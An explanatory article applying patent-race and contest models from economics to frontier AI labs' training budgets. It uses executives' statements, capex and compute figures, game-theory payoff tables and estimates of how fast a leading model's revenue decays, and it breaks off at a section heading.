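# Patent-race and contest models of spending on frontier AI training

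## How a rival's spending enters a lab's training budget

Patent-race and contest models are economic models of rivals who spend money to win something and do not get the money back if they lose. Economists have used them for about fifty years to study drug research, lobbying and sport, and now also apply them to AI labs, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). Each lab sets a training budget for the compute (time on specialised chips), data and staff it uses to develop a model, and spends it before the model earns anything. Economists use these economic models to study how a lab's training budget depends on what other labs spend, and whether competition pushes that budget too high.

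Most executives at the largest companies who have publicly explained their reasoning fear spending too little. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, whether the industry was about to overbuild. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and that Alphabet could put any surplus data centres to other uses for years. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave a similar answer in a podcast interview, Zuckerberg and Heath's *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (2025). Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, quotes him as saying that misspending that much would be "very unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side". His example was a company that builds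 for superintelligence in five years and finds that it is possible in three. By October 2026 Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, was making the point about lead times, saying "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was more cautious when he explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 why Anthropic did not buy far more compute. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a lab has to order them based on a forecast. If he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came in at $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune, 2026). Unlike Alphabet, Anthropic has no search business to absorb such a mistake.

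These people have to defend their budgets to investors, so their remarks are weak evidence that the budgets are right. The remarks also mix concern about capacity with concern about rivals. A company with no rivals could still worry, as Porat does, about running short of capacity when demand arrives. Zuckerberg's fear of being "out of position" sounds more like a worry about rank. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Amodei as saying in December 2025 that there is "a lot of pressure to push things" because companies compete with each other. Contest models isolate this competitive motive.

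### Cloud spending and lab spending

The largest sums in the news are capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on buildings, chips and equipment that last several years. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, expects the five largest cloud companies to spend over $1 trillion on AI capex across 2025 and 2026 (*Annual Economic Report 2026*, 2026). Alphabet spent $13 billion on capex in the quarter Pichai was discussing. Two years later, in the second quarter of 2026, it spent $44.9 billion, and its free cash flow fell below zero for the first time since it went public. Lake puts its plan for the whole of 2026 at up to $205 billion. Meta's capex in the third quarter nearly doubled from a year earlier (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). For AI capex as a whole, Ted Pick, who runs Morgan Stanley, uses the round figure of $1 trillion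 (The Transcript, *Shortage of Capital*, 2026).

Labs spend much less than that. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

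Even these figures overstate training budgets, because a lab also uses compute for inference, which means answering customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference, out of total costs of $9.7 billion. That estimate rests on press reports from before Anthropic filed its stock-market prospectus, and it may be low. It assumes a 2025 loss of $5.2 billion before depreciation and similar charges, but *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the prospectus shows an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Because the two losses are measured differently, the gap between them does not directly show how much training cost the estimate missed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 costs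 at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion.

A training budget is also larger than the price of one training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds that most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models the company never releases. A lab pays for all of this before it knows whether the finished model will lead.

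Some of the larger figures in Anthropic's prospectus are easy to mistake for training budgets. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nearly all of that loss came from an accounting rule that required the company to revalue notes that convert into shares after its shares rose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months. Published totals for the company's future spending commitments differ widely. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts them at $441 billion, Almazora reports a compute bill of $518 billion, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. Much of that compute will presumably go to serving paying customers rather than training.

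Contest models fit the training budget better than they fit capex, because they describe money that improves a lab's chance of leading and is lost if a rival leads instead. A data centre can earn rent whichever lab leads. SpaceX, for example, owns a lab but rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so most of the capex behind that compute was not spent on their race. Analysts apply the models to capex anyway, partly because listed companies publish it every quarter while labs rarely publish training budgets, and partly because Google and Meta are both cloud builders and labs. BIS, for example, fits a contest model to the sector's total AI capex because the investment race may stem partly from a belief that only a few companies will end up with the market.

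### Two labs, two budgets

In a hypothetical example, two labs each choose between a training budget of $10 billion and one of $30 billion, without seeing the other's choice. The lab with the better model will earn profits worth $120 billion in today's money, and the other will earn $20 billion, before subtracting their training budgets. The $120 billion is the prize, and the $100 billion difference between winning and losing is the prize gap. Economists call such a market winner-take-most because the leader earns much more than its rival, but the rival still earns something. In reality, the size of the gap depends heavily on how long a lead lasts.

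The training budget is a sunk cost, which the lab cannot recover if the project fails or the rival wins. Each lab's chance of winning equals its share of the two labs' combined spending. Equal budgets therefore give even odds, while a lab that spends $30 billion against a rival's $10 billion has a 75% chance of winning.

A lab compares its options by their expected values, multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. A lab that spends high against a low-spending rival expects ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 20 = 95 and keeps 65 after paying its budget of 30. The table's fourth column gives this figure for every pair of choices, in billions of dollars. The last column is for a variant of the game.

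| Lab A's budget | Lab B's budget | A's chance of winning | Payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) if any high budget also costs each lab 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1/2 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| High | Low | 3/4 | 65, 35 | 55, 25 |
| Low | High | 1/4 | 35, 65 | 25, 55 |
| High | High | 1/2 | 40, 40 | 30, 30 |

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In the fourth column, if lab B spends low, lab A gets 65 from a high budget and 60 from a low one. If B spends high, A gets 40 from a high budget and 35 from a low one. High is A's best response either way, and by symmetry it is B's too. Both labs therefore spend high and get 40 each, though each would get 60 if both spent low. The extra $40 billion they spend between them doesn't change their odds, which are even in both cases.

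The pair (high, high) is a Nash equilibrium because each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing its choice alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma: each player has one choice that is best whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both make it than if neither did. B's high budget lowers A's payoff by 25 whichever budget A chooses, so it does not affect A's decision to spend high.

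Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he was worried about the world's building plans but not his own company's, according to Kiplinger. He was referring to new cloud firms without the revenue to support their promises. The table shows that such a judgement can be coherent even among well-run labs, because each budget makes sense given the other but the total is wasteful.

The result depends on the gap between what the winner and loser earn, not on the size of the winner's prize alone. The extra $20 billion always raises a lab's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, so it pays only if the gap exceeds $80 billion. If the winner still earns $120 billion but the loser earns $60 billion instead of $20 billion, the gap falls to $60 billion. The extra $20 billion then adds only $15 billion to a lab's expected earnings, so both labs spend low. Predicting training budgets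 therefore requires knowing what the second-best lab earns as well as what the best one does.

The other uses Pichai mentioned for surplus equipment reduce a lab's loss if it falls behind, but they also make a race more likely because they lower the net cost of spending more. Suppose the loser still earns $60 billion, and a lab can recover half of the extra $20 billion by putting the chips to other work. The high budget then costs only $10 billion more than the low one and raises expected earnings by $15 billion, so both labs again choose the high budget. Each keeps $70 billion, compared with $80 billion if both had chosen the low one.

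### Restraint as a second equilibrium

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, though people often treat the description as settled. The last column of the table adds the assumption that if one or both labs spend high, each loses a further 10, perhaps because hurried work leads to an accident that frightens customers away from the whole industry.

Now if B spends low, A keeps 60 by spending low and only 55 by spending high, so (low, low) is a Nash equilibrium. If B spends high, the damage occurs whatever A spends, and A gets 30 from a high budget but 25 from a low one, so (high, high) is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Both labs prefer the restrained outcome, and once there, neither has a reason to leave it. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*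 makes the same argument about states and catastrophic risk. It concludes that an agreement in a stag hunt does not strictly need penalties, and that the hard part is verification, since each side must be confident that the other will comply.

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B spending low. A's expected payoff is then 60*q* + 25(1 − *q*) from a low budget and 55*q* + 30(1 − *q*) from a high one. The two are equal at *q* = ½, so A should spend low if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, and spend high otherwise. In this case, A's best budget depends on what it expects B to spend. If the shared loss rises from 10 to 20, the threshold falls to *q* = ¼.

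The same calculation yields a third equilibrium, in which each lab chooses a high or low budget at random with equal probability. Randomising in this way is called a mixed strategy. It can be an equilibrium because a lab whose rival randomises at those odds expects the same payoff from either budget. Few labs would set a training budget at random, but the probabilities can also be read as each lab's uncertainty about what the other will do.

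The table also assumes that the total to be won stays fixed however much the labs spend, and an optimist about AI spending would dispute this. Porat responds to talk of wasted capital by saying that Alphabet cannot build fast enough to meet demand. If two high budgets together produce models so much better that each lab expects over $20 billion more in profit than the table allows, both labs prefer (high, high) to (low, low), and competition has cost them nothing. Game theorists call this case deadlock, and neither lab would agree to mutual restraint.

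The table assumes a contest in the narrow sense, where spending more raises a lab's chance of winning or its share of the prize. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and every lab pays its bid. In a patent race, spending more brings the expected finish forward, so budgets affect when a lab wins as well as which lab wins.

### Three yardsticks for overspending

Whether the labs in the table spend too much depends on whose choice their spending is compared with. Economists use three such benchmarks.

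- **The lone firm** is a single lab with no rivals. In the table it would win at either budget, so it would spend $10 billion and keep 110.
- **The cartel** is all the labs acting together to maximise their combined profit. It would choose two low budgets, $20 billion in all, because that leaves the pair with 120, against 80 when both spend high.
- **The planner** counts everyone, including customers and bystanders. It ignores profit that merely moves from one lab to another, and it adds the benefits that labs cannot charge for and the harms they do not pay for.

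The table leaves out benefits to customers, so it cannot show which outcome the planner prefers. In the original version, two high budgets cost $40 billion more than two low ones. If the better models give users more than $40 billion of extra benefit beyond what they pay, and harm no one else, the planner prefers the race to the cartel's lower spending. The same $60 billion of training would then be three times what the cartel would choose but still worthwhile for society, which is one reason published estimates of overspending disagree.

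## What a leading model earns, and for how long

The two-lab example assumed a prize gap of $100 billion. A real lab has to estimate that figure, which depends on how much extra profit the better model earns each year and for how long.

Suppose leading adds *F* dollars a year to a lab's profit at first, and this extra profit then shrinks at a steady rate *d*. Money that arrives later is also worth less today, because the lab could have earned a return on it in the meantime. The discount rate *i* measures that loss. After *t* years the lead still earns *F*e^(−*dt*) a year, and a dollar at that date is worth e^(−*it*) now. Multiplying the two and adding up over all future years gives

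Prize = *F* / (*i* + *d*)

If the losing lab earns nothing, *F* is the winner's entire profit. If the loser still earns something, *F* is the difference between the two labs' profits, and the formula gives the prize gap.

Economists often state fast rates of decay in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm of a quantity. A fall of one log point leaves e^(−1), or 37%, of the starting amount, and a fall of 3.2 log points leaves 4%. Log points are convenient because successive falls can be added together, which doesn't work for percentages (two successive falls of 50% make a fall of 75%). The table applies the formula to a lead that is initially worth $20 billion a year, with a discount rate of 10%.

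| Decay, log points a year | Lost in the first year | Time to lose half | Value of a $20 billion-a-year lead | Yearly profit needed for a lead worth $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 96% | 11 weeks | $6 billion | $264 billion |
| 0.6 | 45% | 14 months | $29 billion | $56 billion |
| 0 | none | never | $200 billion | $8 billion |

The last column refers to the earlier example of the two labs, in which an extra $20 billion of training was profitable only if the prize gap exceeded $80 billion. Whether a lead can plausibly be worth that much depends far more on the decay rate than on any likely error in the discount rate.

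### How fast a model loses its revenue

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the evidence for both positive rates in the table. The December 2026 version uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from nearly every lab. Buyers pay by the token, a fragment of text, and can change models by editing one line of code. The researchers used archived copies of the site's public rankings to reconstruct the weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They matched these sales to prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking organisation.

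A version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Weights do not wear out, so when a version's share of revenue falls, buyers have probably found something better. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability at launch. They measured from four weeks after launch, because buyers take time to adopt a new model. From that point, the median version lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20, and kept about 4% of it after a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 18% of the marketplace's paid revenue but had less than 1% a year after its launch.

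The decline of 3.2 log points a year is a central value. Different ways of measuring it give rates from 2.4 to 3.6, which would put the value of the $20 billion lead between $5.4 billion and $8 billion. The lowest estimates of the decline cover only versions still on sale after a year, which leaves out some that fell faster.

These are shares of a market that was growing very quickly. OpenRouter's paid revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version that survived the year earned only 8% less in dollars at the end than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the labs did. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if its revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the version's dollar earnings would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

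A lab choosing a training budget should count market growth, because growth raises the lab's revenue. National accountants reasonably leave growth out of depreciation, since it raises the value of every version alike. If the market grows at rate *g*, the prize becomes *F* / (*i* + *d* − *g*), as long as *g* is less than *i* + *d*. At one log point a year, slightly below OpenAI's recent pace, growth raises the value of the fast-decaying lead from $6 billion to $8.7 billion.

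To find out who gained the lost share, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the competition as a whole improved each week, using the combined share of models at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. If the appeal of these models themselves stays constant, any fall in their combined share must come from better alternatives. By this measure, newer versions from other labs took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The lab's own newer versions took 10% to 14%, or about a third if buyers tend to stay with one lab. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

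The four-fifths figure depends on that choice of baseline. If the baseline is models at least a year old, the part attributed to rivals drops to 53%, although few models were that old in the early data. Zhang and colleagues also compared individual releases and found that an older model's loss over eight weeks was unrelated to how good the new rival was. They attribute this to overlapping releases, since the average eight-week window contains three comparable ones.

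Other researchers studying launches on the same marketplace found little sign that new models took customers from rivals. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped, but use of rival models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users quickly without a visible fall in the use of other models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and saw the same pattern when xAI, Elon Musk's lab, launched a cheap coding model.

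The two sets of results are compatible because Fradkin and Demirer counted tokens over a few weeks, while Zhang and colleagues tracked shares over a year. A new model that attracts new business lowers every older model's share even if no existing customer leaves. Rivals therefore gained some of their share by attracting new business rather than the older version's existing customers.

### Why rivals' progress sets the rate

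Zhang and colleagues explain the decay with a logit, a standard model of how buyers choose among competing products. Each version has a score, and its share of sales is proportional to e raised to that score:

Score = *θ* × capability − *λ* × log of price + other features

Capability is derived from benchmark results and expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely models differ. The coefficient *θ* measures how sensitive demand is to capability, and *λ* measures how sensitive it is to price. Zhang and colleagues estimate *θ* at 2.74, so a model one standard deviation better than an otherwise identical rival sells about 15 times as much (e^2.74).

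Suppose one version stays as it is while every alternative improves by *g* standard deviations a year (here *g* is growth in capability, not in the market). The alternatives' scores rise by *θg* a year. If the version's share of sales is *s*, that share then falls at the rate

*d* = *θ*(1 − *s*)*g*

The factor (1 − *s*) appears because a version does not compete with itself, and it is close to 1 for a version with a small share. If a version has 10% of sales and all its rivals improve by half a standard deviation, which is about six months of progress at recent rates, its share falls below 3%.

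Frontier capability grew by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and frontier versions held an average of 1.6% of sales during their first year. With these values, the formula gives a decay of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 log points a year. The accounting of who gained share gives 2.56, without using the estimate of *θ* or the growth rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on twelve uses of AI. Demand was most sensitive to capability in programming, where a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks, compared with 29 weeks in role-play. Across the twelve uses, actual decay averaged 0.96 times the predicted rate. For versions released after the data used to estimate the sensitivities, it averaged 1.03 times the predicted rate. The formula clearly failed for translation, where it predicts that the share should halve in about five months but the data show no decay. The test also used growth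 rates that nobody could have known in advance. When the researchers took the growth rates from the earlier period too, the estimates became too imprecise to be informative, so the formula is less useful for forecasting decay than for explaining past decay.

The main implication for contest models is that rivals' spending reduces the value of the prize as well as a lab's chance of winning it. If all the other labs doubled their rate of improvement, decay would double to about 5.6 log points a year, and the $20 billion lead would be worth $3.5 billion instead of $7 billion. A model with a fixed prize leaves out this effect. Even so, Zhang and colleagues argue that labs invest less in the race than would be best for society.

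### The model and the capability behind it

In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Anthropic made both models, and it had the highest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues studied. The lead in tokens changed more often. Demirer and colleagues found Anthropic, Google and xAI each in first place at some point in 2025. Revenue is the better measure of the prize, because a cheap model can process many tokens and earn little.

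Zhang and colleagues therefore separate a model version from the capability that the lab carries forward. Training a model also leaves the lab with data, methods, infrastructure and a partly trained base for its next models. To measure how long that advantage lasts, they studied 47 releases that each moved the releasing lab up by at least 0.15 standard deviations relative to the average of the five leading labs. The typical gain was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. If two labs charged the same price and were otherwise alike, a lead of 0.51 would give the leading lab about 80% of sales under the estimated demand model, and a lead of 0.20 about 63%.

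Zhang and colleagues estimate from such episodes that carried-forward capability decays by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year. The 90% confidence interval for the main measure is wide, from 0.17 to 1.42, so the $20 billion lead could be worth from $13 billion to $74 billion. When they counted only larger jumps, the interval included zero. They found no measurable decay within a year in the extra revenue that came with a jump, but that estimate is also imprecise.

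A version probably does not earn enough to cover the research behind it. Zhang and colleagues studied ten versions for which they had a rough estimate of the cost of the final training run. Assuming that 60% of revenue was left after the cost of serving customers, they estimated that the median version earned 2.6 times the cost of its final run over its lifetime. But in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute as on the final runs of that year's versions. Spending that much makes sense only if much of it builds something that outlasts the version.

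Market growth widens the difference in value between leads that fade quickly and leads that last. Suppose industry revenue grows by one log point a year (2.7-fold) for two years and then stops. A lead that initially earns $20 billion a year and decays at 3.2 log points a year is worth only $8.7 billion, because most of it has gone before the growth arrives. At 0.6 log points, the same lead is worth $107 billion, up from $29 billion without growth, and exceeds the $80 billion threshold in the two-lab example. A lab that expects rapid growth and believes its advantage will carry over to later models can justify a budget that no single model would repay. Some researchers expect leads to last longer still, or even widen, as labs use their best models to speed up research.

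The formula leaves out the cost of keeping the decay rate slow. Capability earns money only through new versions, and the lab has to pay for each one. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a leading lab that stopped releasing new versions would lose its position at 2.07 log points a year, which would make the $20 billion lead worth about $9 billion. If continuing to release raises that value to $29 billion, it is worthwhile only if the later releases cost less than about $20 billion in today's money.

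In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo think this means labs can never stop investing and collect the profits. They compare the labs with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead, and by 1980 needed a rescue.

No lab reports how much of its spending builds versions and how much builds lasting capability. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several splits on estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 accounts, subtracting the cost of serving customers and the year's loss in the value of past research from revenue. If all the research spending had gone into versions, OpenAI would have had a shortfall of $3.2 billion and Anthropic $1.6 billion. If nine tenths had gone into capability that decays at 0.65 log points, the shortfalls would have been $0.6 billion and $0.2 billion, before paying any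 staff. OpenAI has a surplus only if the calculation leaves out the cost of serving free users or assumes a slower decay than Zhang and colleagues measured.

### Customers who switch more slowly

OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch. It does not cover large companies with negotiated contracts, or people who use a lab's own app, such as ChatGPT. Fradkin reports that the whole marketplace took in just over $200,000 a day in April 2025.

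The missing customers could account for most of the prize. Suppose half of the $20 billion a year comes from buyers who leave at 3.2 log points a year, and the other half from customers who leave at 0.3 log points, or about a quarter each year. The lead is then worth $28 billion, of which $25 billion comes from the slower customers. Applying the average of the two decay rates to the whole $20 billion would give $11 billion.

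The best evidence on established companies comes from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure's AI customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. For most of these customers, one model still accounted for over 90% of use, which the researchers interpret as experimenting with alternatives while relying on a favourite. When GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, the share of firms using the older leading models fell immediately. Azure's popular models at the time were nearly all OpenAI's, so these firms were mostly moving between versions from the same lab. The data show that companies can replace a model quickly, but they are weak evidence of how readily companies would leave the lab that makes it.

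Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect customers to leave easily. They argue that switching providers takes a configuration change, and that a language model has none of the network effects that keep people on Facebook because their friends are there. The one exception they allow is that a lab might learn from its customers' use and improve faster than its rivals, perhaps in coding. But business customers usually keep their data and forbid labs to train on it.

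Coding agents and other tools that act on a company's systems may be harder to replace than a simple connection to a model, because the company has to set up permissions and build the tools into its testing process. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) counts this work among the switching costs that protect American labs, along with users' accumulated chat histories. A large enough price difference can evidently outweigh these costs, as the paper also cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the much cheaper models of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab.

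Consumers also use several services. The 170 active users of chat assistants surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used an average of 2.8 each, and only 17.6% used just one. But people who use several services may still be reluctant to give one up. One participant in the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already had information about his love of birds, and teaching Claude the same things would be "just too annoying". Neither study measured how much revenue shifts when a different model becomes the best.

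A lab may therefore keep its customers for longer than it has the best model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that models stay among the best available for their price for only a few months, but warns that default settings, bundling with other software and switching costs could entrench the leading applications built on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the labs' own apps usually move everyone to the newest model on release day, so an old version loses its traffic there at least as fast as on OpenRouter, but the lab keeps the user.

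Loyal customers protect whichever lab already has them, even one that has fallen behind, so loyalty does not simply widen the prize gap. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and without its extended reasoning mode it scored 60.4% on a coding test where Gemini scored 72.9%. Even so, Fradkin found that buyers on OpenRouter used Claude more. He could not tell whether they were responding to qualities the test missed, to the brand, or to how well Claude worked with their coding tools. Whatever the reason, Google gained less from its higher score than it would have if every buyer had switched to the higher-scoring model. When customers are slow to switch, a lab that wins them early can profit for years, and a lab that takes the technical lead later has less to gain.

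## Contests in which spending buys better odds

The two labs in the first example could spend only $10 billion or $30 billion. In a model of lobbying that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each rival can spend any amount. More spending always improves a rival's chance of winning but never makes victory certain while the other is also spending. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) describes the game as two players bidding for a political favour. The higher bidder may still lose, because the politician has other considerations or cannot compare the bids exactly. Similarly, an AI lab that outspends its rival may still lose because of luck in research or because customers' tastes vary.

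If lab *i* spends *x*ᵢ and there are *n* labs, then

Lab *i*'s chance of winning = *x*ᵢ^*r* / (*x*₁^*r* + *x*₂^*r* + … + *x*ₙ^*r*)

Economists call a rule that sets each lab's chance of winning based on what all the labs spend a contest success function. In a common version, a lab's chance is its spending raised to the power *r*, divided by the sum of every lab's spending raised to the same power. The exponent *r*, called decisiveness, measures how strongly relative spending affects the outcome. If *r* is 0, spending makes no difference. If *r* is 1, a lab's chance equals its share of total spending. If *r* is 2, a lab that outspends its only rival two to one has odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of winning. As *r* grows very large, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender is certain to win.

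### From one lab's choice to an equilibrium

Suppose the winner gets a prize *V* and the losers get nothing. A lab with a chance *p* of winning expects a profit of *pV* − *x*. If it raises its budget by 1%, its own term *x*^*r* grows by about *r*%. The sum in the denominator grows too, but only by *rp*%, because the lab accounts for a fraction *p* of that sum. Its chance therefore rises by *r*(1 − *p*)% of its current value, which is *rp*(1 − *p*) percentage points. That gain is worth *rp*(1 − *p*)*V*/100 and costs *x*/100. The lab gains from spending more until the two are equal, which gives

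*x* = *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *V*

Identical labs spend the same amount in a symmetric equilibrium, so each has a chance of 1/*n*. Substituting this for *p* gives

Each lab's budget = *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

All budgets together = *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*

Corchón reaches the same formulas in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field. The fraction *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*, called the rent dissipation, is the share of the prize that the rivals together spend trying to win it. It does not depend on *V*, so doubling the prize doubles every budget and leaves the fraction kept as profit unchanged.

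The table applies the formulas to three labs and a prize of $300 billion.

| Decisiveness *r* | Each lab spends | All three spend | Each lab's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33.3 billion | $100 billion | $66.7 billion |
| 1 | $66.7 billion | $200 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 1.4 | $93.3 billion | $280 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 1.5 | $100 billion | $300 billion | 0 |

At *r* = 1, the labs together keep a third of the prize as profit, but at *r* = 1.5 they keep none of it, even though each lab chooses its budget sensibly given what the others spend. Adding labs reduces each lab's budget but raises total spending. With the same prize and *r* = 1, two labs spend $75 billion each, or $150 billion in all, and five spend $48 billion each, or $240 billion in all.

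The model also gives a lab's best response to a rival's budget. For two labs, a prize of $100 billion and *r* = 1, Corchón's formula implies that a lab should spend $21 billion if its rival spends $9 billion, $25 billion if the rival spends $25 billion, $21 billion if the rival spends $49 billion, and nothing if the rival spends $100 billion. The best response therefore rises until the rival spends $25 billion, then falls. In equilibrium each lab spends $25 billion. The two labs in the first example would also choose this amount if they could pick any budget, since their prize gap was $100 billion.

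### Why the equilibrium fails when money is too decisive

Each lab's expected profit in the symmetric equilibrium is *V*/*n* minus its budget. This is negative if *r* exceeds *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two labs and 1.5 for three. With three labs and *r* = 2, for example, each lab would spend $133 billion under the formula for a one-in-three chance of $300 billion, an expected loss of $33 billion. Any one of them would do better to spend nothing, but if all three spent nothing, any lab could win the whole prize with a token budget. So no single budget is a best response for all three at once.

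This mistake is possible because setting the value of an extra dollar equal to its cost finds only a budget that is better than nearby ones. When *r* is above 1, the first few billion dollars add very little to a lab's chance of winning, and later billions add more. The lab therefore also has to compare its best substantial budget with staying out.

The formula no longer applies when two players face an *r* above 2. Baye and colleagues showed that the players then choose their spending at random, and that their expected total spending never exceeds the prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) extends the result to *n* identical rivals. If they all behave alike, each has an expected profit of zero once *r* reaches *n*/(*n* − 1).

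Identical labs need not spend the same amount. Cornes and Hartley (2001) find that contests typically have several equilibria when spending has increasing returns, as it does when *r* is above 1. With three labs, a $300 billion prize and *r* = 1.4, each lab in the table's equilibrium spends $93.3 billion and has an expected profit of $6.7 billion. In another equilibrium, two labs each spend $105 billion and have an expected profit of $45 billion, while the third spends nothing because it would expect to lose money at any budget. Because the labs are identical, which equilibrium they reach depends on what each believes the others will do.

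Laboratory experiments fit the corrected theory better than the naive formula. Baye and colleagues discuss a 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt in which pairs of people competed for a prize worth $8. With *r* = 1, the formula predicts that each person will spend $2, and participants spent $2.24 on average. With *r* = 3, it predicts $6 each, or 150% of the prize in total, but participants spent $3.34 each, or 84% of the prize. People playing for $8 are poor stand-ins for labs spending billions, but the researchers set *r* themselves, which is an advantage over field data.

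### What the losers earn

If a loser earns *L* rather than nothing, and the winner earns *W*, a lab expects *L* + *p*(*W* − *L*) − *x*. The lab gets *L* whether it wins or loses, so the payoffs affect its choice of budget only through the gap *W* − *L*, which replaces *V* in every formula.

Suppose three labs will together earn $300 billion after the cost of serving customers, split 60/20/20. The winner gets $180 billion and each loser $60 billion, a gap of $120 billion. At *r* = 1, each lab spends two ninths of the gap, or $26.7 billion, and expects to keep $73.3 billion. If the winner took everything, each would spend $66.7 billion. If the split were 40/30/30, the gap would be only $30 billion and each lab would spend $6.7 billion.

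The calculation assumes that a losing lab gets its $60 billion however little it spends. This is implausible for a lab with almost no training budget, which would have no competitive model to sell. The losers' earnings probably depend on their own spending too. If so, more than the $120 billion gap is at stake.

### A chance of winning or a share of the market

The same formula can describe a market that labs divide. *An Introduction to Contests* defines the contest success function as giving each contestant's probability of winning or, when the prize is divided, its share. If three equal labs each get a third of a $300 billion market, their expected earnings are the same as if each had a one-in-three chance of winning the whole market, so at *r* = 1 each lab again spends $66.7 billion.

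The equivalence holds only if a lab cares solely about its average profit. In the divided market each lab is certain to keep $33.3 billion, whereas in the lottery two of the three lose their entire budgets. That difference matters greatly to a lab that could go bankrupt, as Amodei feared for Anthropic. The equivalence also requires profit to rise in proportion to market share, with no bonus for being first. If the leader can charge higher prices or use its sales to improve faster, the last few percentage points of market share are worth more than the first few.

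A lab's spending is better described as increasing its market share when customers divide their purchases among labs by task and taste, as many buyers of AI models do. Describing it as increasing the lab's chance of winning fits better if one lab will become the default for nearly everyone but nobody yet knows which.

The same sales can imply very different budgets, depending on how the contest is described. Suppose the three labs divide $300 billion in sales in the ratio 60/20/20. If the positions are fixed prizes for first, second and third place, and the labs were equally likely to finish first, they spent $80 billion between them. If the shares instead respond to each lab's spending, the rule *x* = *rp*(1 − *p*)*V* gives $72 billion for the leader and $48 billion for each of the others at *r* = 1, or $168 billion in total. The leader has then spent one and a half times as much as each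 rival but has three times the sales, so it must be getting twice as much in sales from each dollar it spends.

### Why even matches cost the most

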